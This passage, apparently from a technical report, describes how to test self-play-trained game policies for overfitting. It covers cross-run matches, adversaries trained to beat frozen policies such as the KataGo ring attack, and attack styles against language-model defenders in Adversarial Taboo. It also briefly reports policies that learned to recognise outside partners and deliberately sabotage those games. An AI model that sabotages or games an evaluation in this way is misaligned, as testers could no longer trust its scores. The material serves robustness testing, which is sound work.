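Dialogues in the semi-competitive game also became shorter over training, and their vocabulary shrank. Scores with humans rose at the same time, even though the shorter dialogues and smaller vocabulary look like two copies settling into a private routine. Liao and colleagues suggest that the procedure filtered out long arguments because they more often ended without a deal.

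SPAG's conversations also shrank, and Cheng and colleagues report that individual utterances did too. They describe the players as choosing to win with less communication, which could be a sign of skill. But SPAG's rewards favour quick wins, and discarding draws further favours short games because draws always last the full five turns.

An overfitted defender would look the same as a skilled one. If the copy of the model playing the attacker always hints in one recognisable way, the defender can learn to guess after a single hint. To tell this from skill, a tester can record how often early guesses are right, both against the copy and against attackers from other sources. A skilled defender should guess early and correctly against both, while an overfitted one would guess just as early against an unfamiliar attacker but be wrong more often.

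The rising win rate against GPT-4 is some evidence of skill, but it is weaker because SPAG's models had learned from GPT-4's games. Shorter dialogues alone are a reason to run this test, but they do not show whether the models became more skilled or overfitted to their training partner.

### SPIRAL's comparison with fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues claim that self-play prevents overfitting, and they support this with two win rates. The self-play model won 50 to 52% of its games against its copy from 16 steps earlier. The model trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite went from winning 0% of its games against Gemini to winning 62.5%, which they interpret as learning to exploit that opponent.

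The first rate would be close to 50% however well the model played, because 16 steps out of 400 change the model only slightly. The Gemini-trained model would probably also score near 50% against its own copy from 16 steps earlier.

The second rate can rise because Gemini stays the same, and it would rise for a model with better general skills too. Liu and colleagues' own figures for the self-play model follow almost the same path in Kuhn poker, against the closely related Gemini-2.0-Flash:

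| Training step | Gemini-trained model against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | Self-play model against Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0% (step 16) | 6.25% (step 0) |
| 128 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 68.8% |

If the left-hand column shows exploitation of a fixed opponent, the right-hand column cannot show general skill without some further evidence to separate them.

All these figures also come from few games. Liu and colleagues do not state how many they used for the Gemini-trained model, but 0%, 37.5% and 62.5% are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. Five wins in eight games give a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 91%. The self-play model's figures come from about 16 games each and are not much more precise. Even with eight games, the rise from zero is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 37.5% and 62.5% could easily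 be.

Liu and colleagues also compared training opponents by reasoning scores, where self-play came out well ahead and random moves led to collapse. Two of the eight benchmarks show how unevenly Qwen3-4B-Base changed after training on Kuhn poker:

| Training opponent | Average of eight benchmarks | AMC-23 (competition mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 42.4 | 47.2 |
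| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 | 31.6 | 43.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 | 29.8 | 55.5 |
| Its own copy | 43.4 | 61.2 | 57.7 |

The Gemini-trained model's average score barely changed, but its competition mathematics score fell sharply and its MMLU-Pro score rose almost as much as it did with self-play. Learning only Gemini's weaknesses would not explain the MMLU-Pro gain.

Reasoning scores cannot show whether a policy depends on its training opponent, but existing models could be used to test this directly. The Gemini-trained and Mistral-trained models could each play both Gemini and Mistral. If each model did better against its own training opponent than general differences in strength between the models and between the opponents would explain, that would be overfitting. Testing the self-play model against the same two opponents would then show whether it avoids the problem.

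### Comparing independent training runs

A tester can also look for overfitting without an outside opponent by repeating the training with another random seed. The resulting models were trained the same way, but each has adapted to its own partner.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced joint-policy correlation, a measure of this overfitting, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained pairs of players several times and matched player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. On one map of a laser-tag game, players lost 34.2% of their reward when their partner came from a different run. They had no such loss in an apple-collecting game or a pathfinding game. The problem grew worse as players saw less of their surroundings, which is a reason to check Kuhn poker, with its hidden cards, more carefully than tic-tac-toe.

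The laser-tag measure does not apply directly to zero-sum games, because one side's loss is the other's gain. If every run plays every other run in both seats, with draws counted as half a win, the average score is 50% whether or not the policies have overfitted. A tester can instead check whether a model that has improved against its own earlier checkpoint has also improved against an earlier checkpoint from another run.

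Suppose run A's model at step 400 wins 70% of its games against its own checkpoint from step 200. If that progress is general, the model should do about as well against run B's checkpoint from step 200, which has had the same amount of training. If it wins only 52% of those games, most of its apparent progress seems to come from learning to counter its own earlier habits.

These numbers are hypothetical, but a 70% win rate is realistic. SPIRAL's three win rates against the model from 16 steps earlier average 51.6%. If such gains add up as they would in a transitive game, the model at step 400 would beat the model at step 200 in about 69% of games.

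Run B might also just be stronger than run A, so the tester needs the reverse match as well:

| Match | Both runs overfitted | Run B simply stronger |
|---|---|---|
| A at step 400 against A at step 200 | 70% | 70% |
| B at step 400 against B at step 200 | 70% | 70% |
| A at step 400 against B at step 200 | 52% | 52% |
| B at step 400 against A at step 200 | 52% | 83% |

The 83% assumes the game is transitive, so that advantages multiply as odds. A win rate of 70% means odds of 2.33 to 1, and 52% means 1.08 to 1. Run B's early checkpoint must therefore be $2.33/1.08 = 2.15$ times as strong as run A's. Multiplying this advantage by run B's own progress gives its later model odds of $2.33 \times 2.15 = 5.0$ to 1 against run A's early checkpoint, or 83%. Without overfitting, the geometric mean of the odds in the two cross-run matches should be about 2.33, the same as within each run.

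With 200 games per match, the difference between 70% and 52% has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, so a gap of 18 points is unlikely to be chance. Training takes more compute than the matches, and one SPIRAL run on the 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors. But Liu and colleagues have already trained their main model with three seeds, which would be enough for three comparisons within runs and six between them.

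Two runs may not be enough, because both can settle on the same convention. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), policies from 320 training runs on small coordination games fell into classes whose members worked well together. If there were two equally likely conventions, two runs would settle on the same convention half the time, and the test would miss the overfitting. With five runs, all would settle on the same convention only 1 time in 16.

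The risk that runs share a weakness is greater for language models, because the runs usually start from the same base model. If that model almost never bluffs, every run may inherit the habit, and matches between runs will not expose it. In SPAG, every run would also start from the same model trained to imitate GPT-4. A gap between runs is good evidence of overfitting, but finding no gap is much weaker evidence of robustness unless some runs start from a different base model.

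A developer should also keep the test with outside partners separate from training. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes what can happen when training rewards a policy for doing well with its own partner and badly with outsiders, in order to produce varied styles of play. The policies learned to recognise which kind of partner they had and deliberately sabotaged games with outsiders, so their low scores in those games no longer showed how different their normal play was.

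## Testing with an opponent trained to beat the frozen policy

Held-out opponents and models from other training runs expose a weakness only if one of them happens to exploit it. A trained adversary searches for weaknesses by trial and error. The tester stops updating the policy and trains the adversary in games against it, rewarding the adversary only for winning. The adversary may learn a strategy that any competent opponent would beat, as long as the frozen policy loses to it.

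### Running the test

Freezing the policy turns a two-player learning problem into a one-player problem. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) describe this for poker in *AlphaExploitem*. Once the opponent's policy is frozen, the adversary still faces hidden cards and uncertain replies, but the probabilities behind them no longer change. Ordinary reinforcement learning suits such problems, and the cycling problem of self-play cannot occur, because nothing the adversary does changes the frozen policy.

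A frozen language model meets this condition even if its prompt contains earlier hands, as in SPIRAL's version of Kuhn poker. The model may play the same card differently in the fifth hand than in the first, but it still maps prompts to responses by the same rule. The adversary then has to learn from whole matches, since a bluff in one hand may benefit the bluffer only in a later one.

Since no opponent can outscore a best response, the adversary's score sets a minimum for exploitability. If one adversary, $a_1$, plays the first seat and another, $a_2$, plays the second, then

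$$E \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,u_2(\pi_1, a_2) + u_1(a_1, \pi_2)\,]$$

where $E$ is the policy's exploitability averaged over both seats. If the tester picks the adversary's best checkpoint, the scores must come from new games that played no part in the choice. In a word game, those games also need target words that the adversary has not practised on.

A score is hard to interpret without the adversary's training budget, because an adversary trained far more than the policy may just be a better player. The tester should also read some of the games to see how the adversary wins. A well-timed bluff and a trick that causes a scoring error could produce the same win rate but need different fixes.

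### A weakness that a copy and an equilibrium opponent miss

The table gives the first player's average winnings in each of the six equally likely deals of one-hand Kuhn poker, with a one-chip ante and a one-chip bet. The second player bets or calls only with the King. The first player follows one of three policies: betting or calling only with the King, doing the same but also betting every Jack, or playing an equilibrium policy.

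| First player's card | Second player's card | Same habit | Also bets every Jack | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | +1 | −1/3 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −2 | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | King | −1 | −1 | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| King | Queen | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **+1/6** | **−1/18** |

Betting with the Jack changes the result of only two deals. An opponent with the Queen folds, so the first player wins a chip instead of losing one, while an opponent with the King calls, so the first player loses two chips instead of one. On average, betting improves the first player's result by a sixth of a chip per hand.

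No first player can do better against this opponent. Betting the Queen would only make the second player fold the Jack, which the Queen already beats, and would lose an extra chip to the King. A first player with the King wins one chip whether it bets or checks. The best response therefore averages +1/6, whereas optimal play by the second player would limit any first player to −1/18. The policy's exploitability in this seat is the difference, 2/9 of a chip per hand.

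The equilibrium player in the table bets every King and a third of its Jacks, and calls with the Queen two thirds of the time. The second player earns 1/18 of a chip per hand against it, the full value of the game. The equilibrium player bluffs just often enough to make calling and folding equally good for an opponent with the Queen, so an opponent who always folds the Queen loses nothing. Neither does an opponent who never bluffs with the Jack. Against an equilibrium player, an opponent loses chips by making bad moves, such as calling with the Jack, but not by making good moves at the wrong frequencies.

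Some equilibrium opponents reveal even less. Kuhn poker has many equilibrium policies for the first player, and one of them always checks at the start. Against that policy, a second player who would fold the King to an opening bet never makes that mistake, because it never faces an opening bet.

Testing against the copy shows only a faint sign of the weakness. A tester who knows the value of the game could notice that the second player averages 0, where an optimal player would average at least 1/18. That shortfall is a quarter of the true exploitability, and averaging self-play results over both seats would hide it. Testing against either the copy or the equilibrium opponent doesn't show that this player folds too many Queens.

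The same habit also loses chips in the first seat. A second player who bets every Jack after a check wins an average of a third of a chip per hand from the policy. Over both seats, the policy's exploitability is 1/4. Yet against an equilibrium opponent it earns exactly the value of the game in either seat, so it would get a perfect score in the Kuhn poker test that Yuan and colleagues used for MARSHAL.

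Experiments with learned poker players fit this example. Murgoci and colleagues wrote a set of deliberately flawed players for Kuhn poker. An agent trained only against strong versions of itself, a method meant to approach equilibrium, won only about 0.03 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand from these flawed players. An agent that had trained against flawed players and could see a record of earlier hands won about 0.38 big blinds per hand.

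### KataGo and the ring attack

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against frozen versions of it. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but not read its parameters.

Each adversary started from a random network, partly to encourage it to explore unusual strategies instead of becoming another strong Go player. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game to KataGo at full strength, so training began against an early KataGo checkpoint and moved to later ones as the adversary improved. In a later attack, KataGo's search per move also increased during training.

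The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

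Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program and found a more serious weakness, so a tester who had stopped earlier might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

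The second adversary used 14% as much training compute as KataGo. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. It must therefore be exploiting a particular flaw in KataGo rather than having become a strong player with less compute.

A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack by reading the adversary's games. The expert then used it, without help from a computer, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

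The adversary itself was much less effective against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. KataGo checkpoints also had different weaknesses, and an attack trained on an early one did not work well on later ones. Testing a policy with an adversary trained against a different policy can therefore badly underestimate how vulnerable it is to an adversary trained against it directly.

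### Retraining and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. A later version, using only 32 search steps per move, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training, this time against retrained versions of KataGo. The adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games against the same version, which now used 4,096 search steps per move.

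Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that each new version of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a further adversary then learned to beat that version. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all three:

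| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo from December 2023, retrained on ring positions | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | under 5% | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
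| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | – | 78% |

The adversary in the first row learned a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and cannot recapture in time. The others used variants of the ring attack. People see little difference between these variants and find them equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against the next.

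The defences stopped the attacks that KataGo had already faced, and they made new attacks less effective when it searched deeply. Developers therefore need to test a retrained policy against a new adversary, because testing it only against the old one will probably show a large improvement whether or not the underlying weakness has gone.

The same kind of attack also beat the program with a vision transformer, so Tseng and colleagues regard self-play training as a likely cause of the weakness. If a program plays only opponents that evaluate positions as it does, training may never correct the errors they share. They did not test this by training an equally strong program without self-play, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

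### What a failed attack shows

The nine-round experiment also shows that a failed attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, but the final adversary beat all three versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

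The final version of KataGo also fared very differently against two adversaries. The separately trained one won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The last adversary of the series won 42% even at 65,536. If Tseng and colleagues had used only the separately trained adversary, KataGo would have seemed almost safe with deep search.

A failed attack is more informative if the tester also tries the same method on a policy with a known weakness. In Kuhn poker, this could be a player who bets only with the King. If the adversary does not learn to bet the Jack against that player, its failure against the policy under test is not evidence that the policy is robust. Murgoci and colleagues use a similar measure, dividing an agent's winnings from a flawed player by the most that anyone could win from that player. An adversary that reaches 95% of this maximum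 on several flawed players is a capable attacker, at least for flaws of that kind.

Starting the adversary from several points also helps. Tseng and colleagues did this to find more varied attacks, and they found the trick with the two gifted stones by starting from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack. A report of a failed attack should state how many adversaries the tester trained, how each one was initialized, how long each trained and whether its score was still rising at the end.

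### Solly and its best-response agents

KataGo's weakness persisted through a great deal of self-play, but in Liar's Poker adversaries won less as self-play went on. In this game, each player holds a few hidden digits, and the players bid on how often a digit occurs across all hands. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is right and pays one to each if it is wrong.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a small neural network called Solly to play a reduced version with three digits per player. Solly is not a language model. Its self-play includes a penalty term that, with two players, helps it converge to equilibrium. The two-player version had these results:

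| Solly's opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's winnings per 100 hands, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | +19 ± 3 |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% | +9 ± 3 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| Adversary trained against Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |

Solly's results against the two language models and against the adversary give opposite impressions of the same policy. The result against humans, from 100 hands, is consistent with either a clear win or a clear loss. Only the adversary exposed a weakness in Solly, with winnings four standard errors above zero. If each side opened the bidding equally often, Solly's exploitability is at least about 0.12 units per hand.

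To see how the weakness changed during training, Dewey and colleagues trained adversaries against a series of Solly's checkpoints in the three-player version. Each adversary played a million steps in a fixed seat against two frozen copies of Solly. The adversaries won about 1.0 unit per round, out of a possible 2, against a checkpoint from early in training. Against much later checkpoints they won about 0.25, with similar results in all three seats.

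The adversaries had the same training budget, so the comparison between checkpoints is fair. The most natural reading is that self-play removed weaknesses, but the remaining weaknesses may be just as damaging and harder to find. Dewey and colleagues found that a larger adversary network won no more often, which makes it less likely that the original network was too small. Both networks could still have got stuck during training, and Dewey and colleagues describe the scores as lower bounds.

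The result is encouraging for self-play, but it does not contradict the KataGo result. Solly still lost to an adversary at the end of training, and its game is much smaller than Go. With three players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees its player a minimum result, so the 0.25 does not measure the distance from perfect play. SPIRAL's training also lacks a penalty like the one used for Solly.

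### Applying the test to language models

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv, limited to papers from June 2025 on, returned no test of SPAG, SPIRAL, MARSHAL or GameSmith against an opponent trained to beat it. Such a test may exist, because none of the queries named SPAG or MARSHAL and the searches did not cover the web or the news. To measure playing strength, Li and colleagues matched their GameSmith model against Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a model trained on SPIRAL's three games, neither of which had been trained to beat it.

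The same test applies to a language model, because a frozen model is a fixed opponent. In Go, KataGo still had a flaw that amateurs could understand after self-play training equivalent to more than 15,000 GPU-days. A SPIRAL run takes only about eight GPU-days, on newer hardware, so there is little reason to think it would remove flaws of this kind.

The win rate of 97% for 14% of the budget depends on Go, KataGo's network and the adversary's search method, so these figures do not carry over to language models. A language model's weakness may also be less surprising. SPIRAL's tic-tac-toe specialist already loses to models that never trained on the game, so a perfect-play program would expose its faults without any training. A trained adversary becomes more useful once a policy plays well against ordinary opponents.

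The tester should also let the adversary play other opponents. An adversary that beats most of them may be the stronger player, while one that beats only the frozen policy has found a specific flaw, as the ring attack did. Both results count towards the lower bound on exploitability, but they suggest different kinds of further training.

#### Board and card games

Looking ahead is practical for an adversary in Go because each position has a limited number of legal moves. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) contrasts such settings with those of language agents, which act by producing open-ended text. But in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, the software extracts a single move from each response, so the adversary can be an ordinary program that doesn't generate text.

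In one-hand Kuhn poker, the tester can skip the training and calculate the best response from the model's sampled choices. Tic-tac-toe has about 4,500 unfinished positions, so the same approach is possible there if the model's choice depends only on the board. A best response calculated from samples will be slightly overfitted to them, so the tester needs to check it in fresh games. The tester can then compare a trained adversary with the calculated best response to see how close the adversary comes to the maximum, before relying on it in a larger game.

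The adversary must see only what a real opponent would see. In poker, for example, the model may name its card in its written reasoning. If the adversary could read that reasoning, its winnings would reflect the leaked card rather than weaknesses in the policy.

An adversary that finds one winning game of tic-tac-toe against a model at temperature zero can repeat it and score 100%. The weakness is real, but it may be limited to a single line of play. To measure how broad it is, testers can repeat the test at the temperature used in practice and count how many different games the adversary wins.

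#### Word games

In Adversarial Taboo, the adversary has to start as a trained language model, because a random network, which the Go adversaries started from, could not write a sentence. Starting from a copy of the frozen policy would give it the same habits and perhaps the same blind spots. A different base model is a better choice, and several, each with its own prompt, would be better still. If the adversary never wins at first, the tester can train it against an earlier, weaker checkpoint of the policy and then move to stronger ones, as was done with KataGo.

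Language models may be easy for such an adversary to exploit. Dewey and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 and o3 bid in Liar's Poker by fixed calculations and generally played as if nobody bluffs. When two copies of o3 played against Solly, each treated the other's bids as evidence of the digits the other held. As far as is known, these habits did not come from self-play on games, but a model trained by self-play could have similar ones and never meet an opponent that exploits them.

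Anyone who can train the policy can manage the compute needed to train an adversary. The twelve self-play runs in Li and colleagues' main comparison took about 9,100 GPU-hours, or roughly 760 each. Training one adversary with as much compute as the policy would about double the GPU-hours for the self-play stage. Splitting the same compute among several adversaries may be better, since a single one can get stuck.

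It will take more effort to work out how the adversary wins than it does in Go, because free text allows more kinds of trick. An attacker might hide the purpose of its questions so well that the defender says the target word unprompted, which is what the game is meant to reward. It might instead ask the defender to list fifty animals, which will probably include the target word "panda". This is within the rules and shows that the defender is too helpful to play well. An adversary in the defender's seat could exploit scoring software that accepts related forms of a word, or send a very long message that makes the attacker break the format. The tester should count these wins separately, fix the software, and then train a new adversary, as Wang and colleagues did after they stopped KataGo from passing too early.

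## Testing with unfamiliar wording, rules and attack styles

Training an adversary can reveal that a policy has a weakness, but the tester must still work out what the weakness is. A tester who already suspects a particular weakness can check for it with less effort by changing only one feature of the test.

| Change | Keep the same | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Notation or wording of the prompt | Rules, size, opponent | Reliance on the text seen in training |
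| Rules or size | Wording, opponent | Poor transfer to a new game |
| Opponent's style | Wording, rules, size | Poor robustness to new opponents |

The effect of new wording or rules is harder to measure when the opponent is also a language model, because the opponent reads the same wording and plays the same game. If it gets worse as fast as the policy does, the win rate stays the same. The tester can avoid this by rewording only the policy's prompt. When the rules change, the tester can use a program that plays each version perfectly as a fixed standard.

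In a word game, an opponent's style includes both its strategy and its wording. To separate the effects of the two, a tester can have another model paraphrase an attacker's messages while keeping their purpose. If the defender does worse against the paraphrases than against the original messages, it is reacting to the wording as well as the strategy.

### The same game in different words

In Li and colleagues' GameSmith, a change of notation may affect the marks on a tic-tac-toe board, the names of the squares or the board's orientation, but not the rules or the size. The centre square might be "4" in one notation and "b2" in another. A policy that understands the game should choose the centre equally often in both. In symbols, it should satisfy

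$$\pi(e(a) \mid e(s)) = \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $e$ translates situation $s$ and move $a$ into the new notation. Li and colleagues call such a policy equivariant.

To measure sensitivity to wording, researchers group games with the same rules, size and seat, then estimate how much the expected result varies between notations. This variance is zero for an equivariant policy, which chooses equivalent moves in every notation. The estimate has to allow for chance, because average results over a finite number of games differ between notations even when the policy treats them all alike.

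Suppose a model plays 200 games in each of five notations and wins 60%, 58%, 55%, 52% and 35%. The variance of these rates is 99.5 squared percentage points. Chance accounts for about 12 of that, which leaves about 87 for differences between notations, or a standard deviation of 9 points. Reporting only the average win rate of 52% would hide the model's poor play in the notation where it wins 35%.

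A variance of zero does not prove that a policy is equivariant. Li and colleagues estimate the variance from self-play, where both copies of the model read the same notation. When both players move at random in tic-tac-toe, the first player wins about 58% of games and loses 29%, for an average result of about +0.30. A model that also averages +0.30 as first player in a familiar notation could play at random in an unfamiliar one without changing the variance.

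A fixed opponent that does not read the notation would expose this failure. Testers can also show the model the same positions in several notations, without playing full games. If a model finds the winning move in 95 of 100 tic-tac-toe positions in one notation but only 60 in another, its performance depends on the notation. SPAG's training used eight rewordings of the prompts, so its test needs a wording outside those eight.

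Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, measured the effect of a paraphrase directly. They trained one language model to write advice between games for another, whose parameters stayed fixed. They then had a third model reword the advice without changing its content:

| Advice given to the player | Rock-paper-scissors | Limit Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −1.36 |
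| Original wording | 3.28 | 2.07 |
| Reworded | 3.12 | 1.65 |

The rock-paper-scissors score is rounds won minus rounds lost in a six-round match, and the poker score is in chips. Rewording the advice removed about 6% of its benefit in rock-paper-scissors and 12% in poker. The player therefore depended mostly on what the advice recommended, though the small losses could be due to wording, chance or slight changes in meaning.

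### SPIRAL on larger games

Liu and colleagues tested their SPIRAL model on a larger version of each of its three training games. They compared it with the untrained base model and with the model trained to imitate Qwen3-32B's winning games. The opponent appears to have been Gemini-2.0-Flash throughout, since the win rates at the training sizes are identical to those against Gemini.

| Game | Version | Base model | Imitation | Self-play |
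|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 3×3 (training) | 17.5% | 46.9% | 54.3% |
| | 5×5 | 5.5% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 3 cards (training) | 21.5% | 43.6% | 53.9% |
| | 5 cards | 21.9% | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| Simple Negotiation | 5 resources (training) | 15.6% | 26.7% | 33.2% |
| | 8 resources | 5.5% | 8.7% | 31.0% |
| Average | Training sizes | 18.2% | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| | Larger sizes | 11.0% | 18.4% | 36.1% |

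The self-play model's average fell by 11 points, and the imitation model's fell by almost 21. The self-play model kept 87% of its gain over the base model, while the imitation model kept only about 35%. This is good evidence that self-play taught something less tied to the training versions than imitation did.

Most of the difference comes from poker and negotiation. Adding two cards to Kuhn poker doesn't change the betting rules and raises the number of decision points in a hand only from 12 to 20. The self-play model lost less than four points, but the imitation model lost 15. In negotiation, the imitation model fell almost to the level of the base model. It may have proposed illegal trades or used the wrong format when the game included new resources.

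In tic-tac-toe, both trained models' win rates fell by 27 to 30 points, though some of that drop may not reflect worse play. If a win on the larger board requires five in a row, either player can force a draw. Every win rate would then be lower if draws were counted as non-wins, as they were in the matches between SPIRAL's specialists.

These results measure transfer to larger games, because the opponent is the same kind in every row. Gemini also plays the larger versions, so a drop in a model's score from one size to the next partly reflects how well Gemini adapts. Comparisons within a row are fairer, since all three models face the same opponent in the same game. To test robustness as well, a tester could repeat both versions of Kuhn poker against an opponent that bluffs far more often than Gemini. The self-play model might keep its score against Gemini in the five-card game but lose heavily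 to the frequent bluffer in the three-card game.

### Direct and indirect attacks in Adversarial Taboo

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), the original work on Adversarial Taboo, shows how much a change of style can matter when the target words stay the same. In its games, a question-writing program attacked and a question-answering program defended. They played five games for each of 563 target words, with at most ten turns per game. The rules are more lenient than SPAG's, because a defender that guesses wrongly loses its only guess but not the game.

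The direct attacker takes a Wikipedia sentence that contains the target and asks a question whose answer is the target. The indirect attacker uses a network of common-sense knowledge to find a concept related to the target, then asks about it. The simplest defender just answers the questions. A second defender guesses as soon as it is confident enough of an answer. A third collects evidence over several turns and often gives its second-best answer to avoid saying the target.

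| Attacker | Defender | Attacker wins | Defender wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Only answers | 99.5% | – | 0.5% |
| Direct | Guesses when confident | 39.7% | 59.9% | 0.4% |
| Indirect | Guesses when confident | 70.8% | 26.1% | 3.1% |
| Indirect | Collects evidence and avoids its best answer | 55.7% | 28.5% | 15.8% |

The defender that guesses when confident beats the direct attacker comfortably, but its win rate drops by 34 points when the attacker becomes indirect, probably because it confidently guesses the related concept and has no guess left for the target. Each row covers more than 2,800 games, so chance cannot explain a drop of that size. When Yao and colleagues replaced the question-answering program with one based on BERT, the win rate fell by almost 30 points.

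The more careful defender loses less often but wins only slightly more often, because most of the losses it avoids become draws. Reporting only the attacker's win rate would make the defence look better than it is.

Yao and colleagues also attacked two ordinary chatbots, ConceptFlow and DialoGPT, with posts taken from Reddit. Neither chatbot made any guesses at the target, so the attacker won or drew every game.

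| How the attacker chooses its posts | Wins against ConceptFlow | Wins against DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The first post originally drew a reply containing the target | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Every post originally drew such a reply | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| A classifier trained on Reddit replies predicts which posts will work | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| The same classifier, trained on the chatbot's own replies | 50.9% | 16.3% |

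The last attack is the most effective against ConceptFlow but only the third most effective against DialoGPT. Yao and colleagues suggest that DialoGPT's replies vary too much for the classifier to predict. Testers therefore cannot assume that the strongest attack on one model will be the strongest on another.

Attackers succeeded more often when the target word was concrete, such as "bicycle", than when it was abstract, such as "intelligence". SPAG's test words were nearly all concrete, so its win rates may not apply to abstract words.

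### Human players

People can play in styles that no developer specified, but they are not always strong opponents. Yao and colleagues had native English speakers defend against the attacker that always chose posts with a suitable original reply. The attacker won 60% of 50 games against people who did not know they were playing, and 46% of 50 games against people who did. The informed players guessed the target word in 10% of games. The 14-point difference in the attacker's win rate has a standard error of about 10 points, so it is unclear whether knowing about the game helped people avoid the word.

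In Hu, Li and colleagues' *GAMEARENA* (2024), people played the attacker in a version of Taboo, trying to make a language model say a target word while the model tried to guess it. Five models, none trained by self-play on games, won between 61% and 67% of their games.

Each model played under five system prompts, and a model's win rate typically varied more across prompts than average win rates varied across models. The standard deviation across prompts ranged from 4 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. If the 2,240 sessions were spread evenly over games, models and prompts, each combination had about 30, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points. The prompt probably contributed to the larger deviations, but part of each is due to chance.

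The win rates are also a poor guide to skill. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can win at Taboo by refusing to answer questions, because it then never says the target word. Mistral Large had the second-best Taboo result, winning 66% of its games, but it won only 2% of the time in a guessing game and never in a game about detecting lies.

SPAG's scoring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A defender who never guesses and never says anything relevant would draw every game and score 50%, because a draw counts as half a win. Yao and colleagues instead had a separate model check whether each reply was relevant to the conversation. A tester who invites human attackers should include such a check and report draws separately.

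### Withholding families of strategy

A fair test of Adversarial Taboo needs more than words withheld from training, because a language model already knows most words, and a habit it has learned with one set will usually work with another. Suppose a defender has learned from self-play to guess whatever the attacker's question describes. In training, the attacker asks which black and white animal eats bamboo, and the defender guesses "panda". In the test, the attacker uses the same attack with a withheld word, asking which grey animal sleeps in eucalyptus trees, and the defender guesses "koala".

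Another attacker might remark that pandas live in eucalyptus trees. A helpful defender replies that those are koalas, and loses. Testing both changes separately could give results like these invented ones:

| Defender's win rate | Direct questions, used in training | False statements, withheld from training |
|---|---|---|
| Words used in training | 70% | 41% |
| Words withheld from training | 68% | 39% |

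Withholding words lowers the score by two points, but withholding the attack style lowers it by 29, so a test that withheld only words would make the defender seem robust.

A better split withholds whole families of strategy, where a family is a way of making the opponent go wrong. The following would be reasonable families for Adversarial Taboo:

| Family | Example with the target "koala" |
|---|---|
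| Direct question | Ask which grey animal sleeps in eucalyptus trees |
| Neighbouring topic | Talk about wildlife parks in Australia |
| False statement | Say that pandas live in eucalyptus trees |
| Request for a list | Ask for twenty Australian animals |
| Decoy | Hint at "kangaroo", so that the defender wastes its guess |

The tester can then build the split in four steps:

1. Sort the attacks in the training records into families, including those in any games the model imitated.
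2. Choose families that do not occur there, or remove some families from the records and retrain the model.
3. Write several attackers for each withheld family, and read some of their games to check that they follow the intended strategy.
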